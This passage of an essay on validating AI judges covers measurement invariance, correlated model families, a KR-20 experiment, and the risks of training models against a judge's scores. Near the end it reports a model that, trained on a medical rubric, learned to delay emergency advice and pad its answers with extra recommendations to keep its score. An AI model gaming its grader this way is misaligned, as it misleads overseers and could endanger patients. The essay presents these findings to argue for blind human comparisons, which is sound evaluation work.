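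Their target is human tests that researchers give to models, whereas an AI judge is itself the measuring instrument. But one of their requirements, measurement invariance, applies to judges as well. If $X$ is the judge's score, $\xi$ is the true quality of an output and $g$ is the model that wrote it, then

$$F(X\mid\xi,g)=F(X\mid\xi)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In other words, equally good outputs should have the same chance of a high score whichever model wrote them. Schultzberg's invented judge, which was slightly harsher on good outputs from a product's new version, broke this rule. A hiring test has the same problem if it favours one group of equally capable applicants, but new kinds of model appear far more often than new kinds of applicant, so a developer has to repeat the check.

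Models are also fewer and more closely related than applicants. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which developers had adapted from a small number of base models. Suppose that $n$ models come in families of $m$, and that results within a family correlate $\rho$. They then provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 45 families of 100 models and a correlation of .80, the 4,500 models are worth about 56. A correlation across whole models can therefore be much less certain than it looks. Controlled changes to texts largely avoid this problem, because a developer can collect as many texts as needed.

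In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) warns more specifically about borrowed statistics such as KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes/no questions ranks the people who take a test. A developer whose judge uses a checklist can calculate KR-20 from the judge's verdicts alone, so it is tempting to use when there are no correct labels.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the right verdicts were known. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts on the 180 answers for which it produced usable output. KR-20 was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no mistakes would have almost the same coefficient.

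The coefficient mostly reflects how the answers vary. In the correct verdicts, the average correlation between checklist items was .098. The formula for averaging $k$ raters, with checklist items in place of raters, gives

$$\frac{10\times .098}{1+9\times .098}=.52$$

without using any information about the judge. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu could move KR-20 from .01 to .68 just by making the answers differ more in how many items they covered. Two other borrowed statistics, which might look like estimates of how often a pass/fail decision is right, also gave a perfect scorer well under 1.

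Zhu's experiment used one judge, but the algebra applies to any judge that scores a set of answers once with one prompt. In hiring, researchers can separate the supervisor's influence on a rating from the worker's because several supervisors rate the same people. Zhu recommends getting correct labels for at least some answers or varying the wording of the judge's instructions. Varying the wording can show whether the verdicts depend on the prompt, but not whether they are right.

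Neither paper rejects psychologists' methods altogether. Zhu considers the statistics sound and objects only to reading them as facts about the judge. Sühr and colleagues want new measures for AI and recommend building them with networks of predictions like Cronbach and Meehl's. *Measurement to Meaning*, which Salaudeen also co-wrote, adapts the psychologists' types of validity to AI. These researchers agree that developers can borrow the psychologists' reasoning if they recheck its assumptions.

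Sühr and colleagues also discuss a reply from Hardt, who argues that a benchmark can be useful without measuring any human-like trait, because it often ranks models in the same order on new data. They accept this for models that developers have trained on the same data. The argument is a reasonable defence of a judge that only ranks finished models of that kind, but it gives much less support to a judge whose scores will train the next model.

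### When developers train against the judge

Applicants can practise for a hiring test, but an employer doesn't normally train them until they pass. A developer can keep training a model as long as the judge's scores rise, and this can change what the scores mean.

For example, suppose a judge's score is $X=.8Q+.6L$, where $Q$ is quality and $L$ is irrelevant style, both with a variance of 1 and independent of each other. The score correlates .80 with quality, and quality accounts for 64% of its variance. Now suppose that the effort of training grows with the square of the change, and that quality takes four times as much effort to change as style. The easiest way to raise the score changes quality and style in the ratio

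$$\frac{.8}{4}:\frac{.6}{1}=1:3$$

If quality improves by .1 standard deviations, style moves by .3, and the score rises by $.08+.18=.26$. Only 31% of that rise comes from quality.

Repeating the validation study on the new model's outputs might not reveal this. If training made every answer equally stylish, only quality would still vary, and the judge's scores would correlate perfectly with it. The judge would still overrate the new model relative to the old one, so a developer needs a separate comparison of the two models.

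Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, argue that a judge effectively becomes part of the treatment once its scores decide which prompt a hospital uses or how a model learns. They describe an AI system that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. One note leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge passes it because none of its questions cover follow-up instructions. If the team then keeps whichever prompt scores highest, such omissions may become more common, even without retraining the model.

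Judges seem especially poor at detecting omissions. In research that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight judge designs could barely tell a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, though they were good at detecting added or altered facts. Telling them to check for completeness didn't solve the problem. They improved somewhat when they checked each fact in the conversation against the note.

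Abou Mrad and colleagues also describe two studies in which training against a medical rubric went wrong. In one, judges that used a rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without one rated its answers as less factually correct. In the other, the model learned to delay crucial advice, such as calling the emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra recommendations. Its answers became less appropriate by doctors' criteria that were not used in training. Neither study measured harm to patients.

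A developer who uses a judge in this way therefore needs evidence about the consequences as well as the scores. Some measurement theorists count the consequences of using a test as part of its validity, and others treat them as a separate question, but the developer needs the evidence either way. Abou Mrad and colleagues want a direct comparison of the old and new systems on cases not used in development. The assessors should grade blind, as the support company's experts did, and should not have built the judge or chosen the new system.

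A second AI judge is not enough to validate the first. In another study that they cite, a new prompt appeared to reduce unsafe overconfidence in medical answers by 24.7 percentage points. The reduction was only 13.1 points when measured with a judge from a different model family. But the prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model, a loss that neither overconfidence figure would have shown.

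The evidence should be stronger when a change could harm more people or would be hard to reverse. Abou Mrad and colleagues think a blind comparison followed by a monitored release may be enough for a small, low-risk change, while a broad, risky one needs a study in ordinary clinical use. Once a team starts revising its system in response to results on a set of test cases, those cases are no longer independent, and the team needs new ones before it decides on a release.

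The developer of the advice judge can do a version of this without a complete criterion for good advice. Counsellors could read a few hundred answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and count how many had missing warnings, unjustified certainty or praise for bad decisions. If any of these faults became more common, the developer would have a reason to stop training, even if the judge's scores were still going up.
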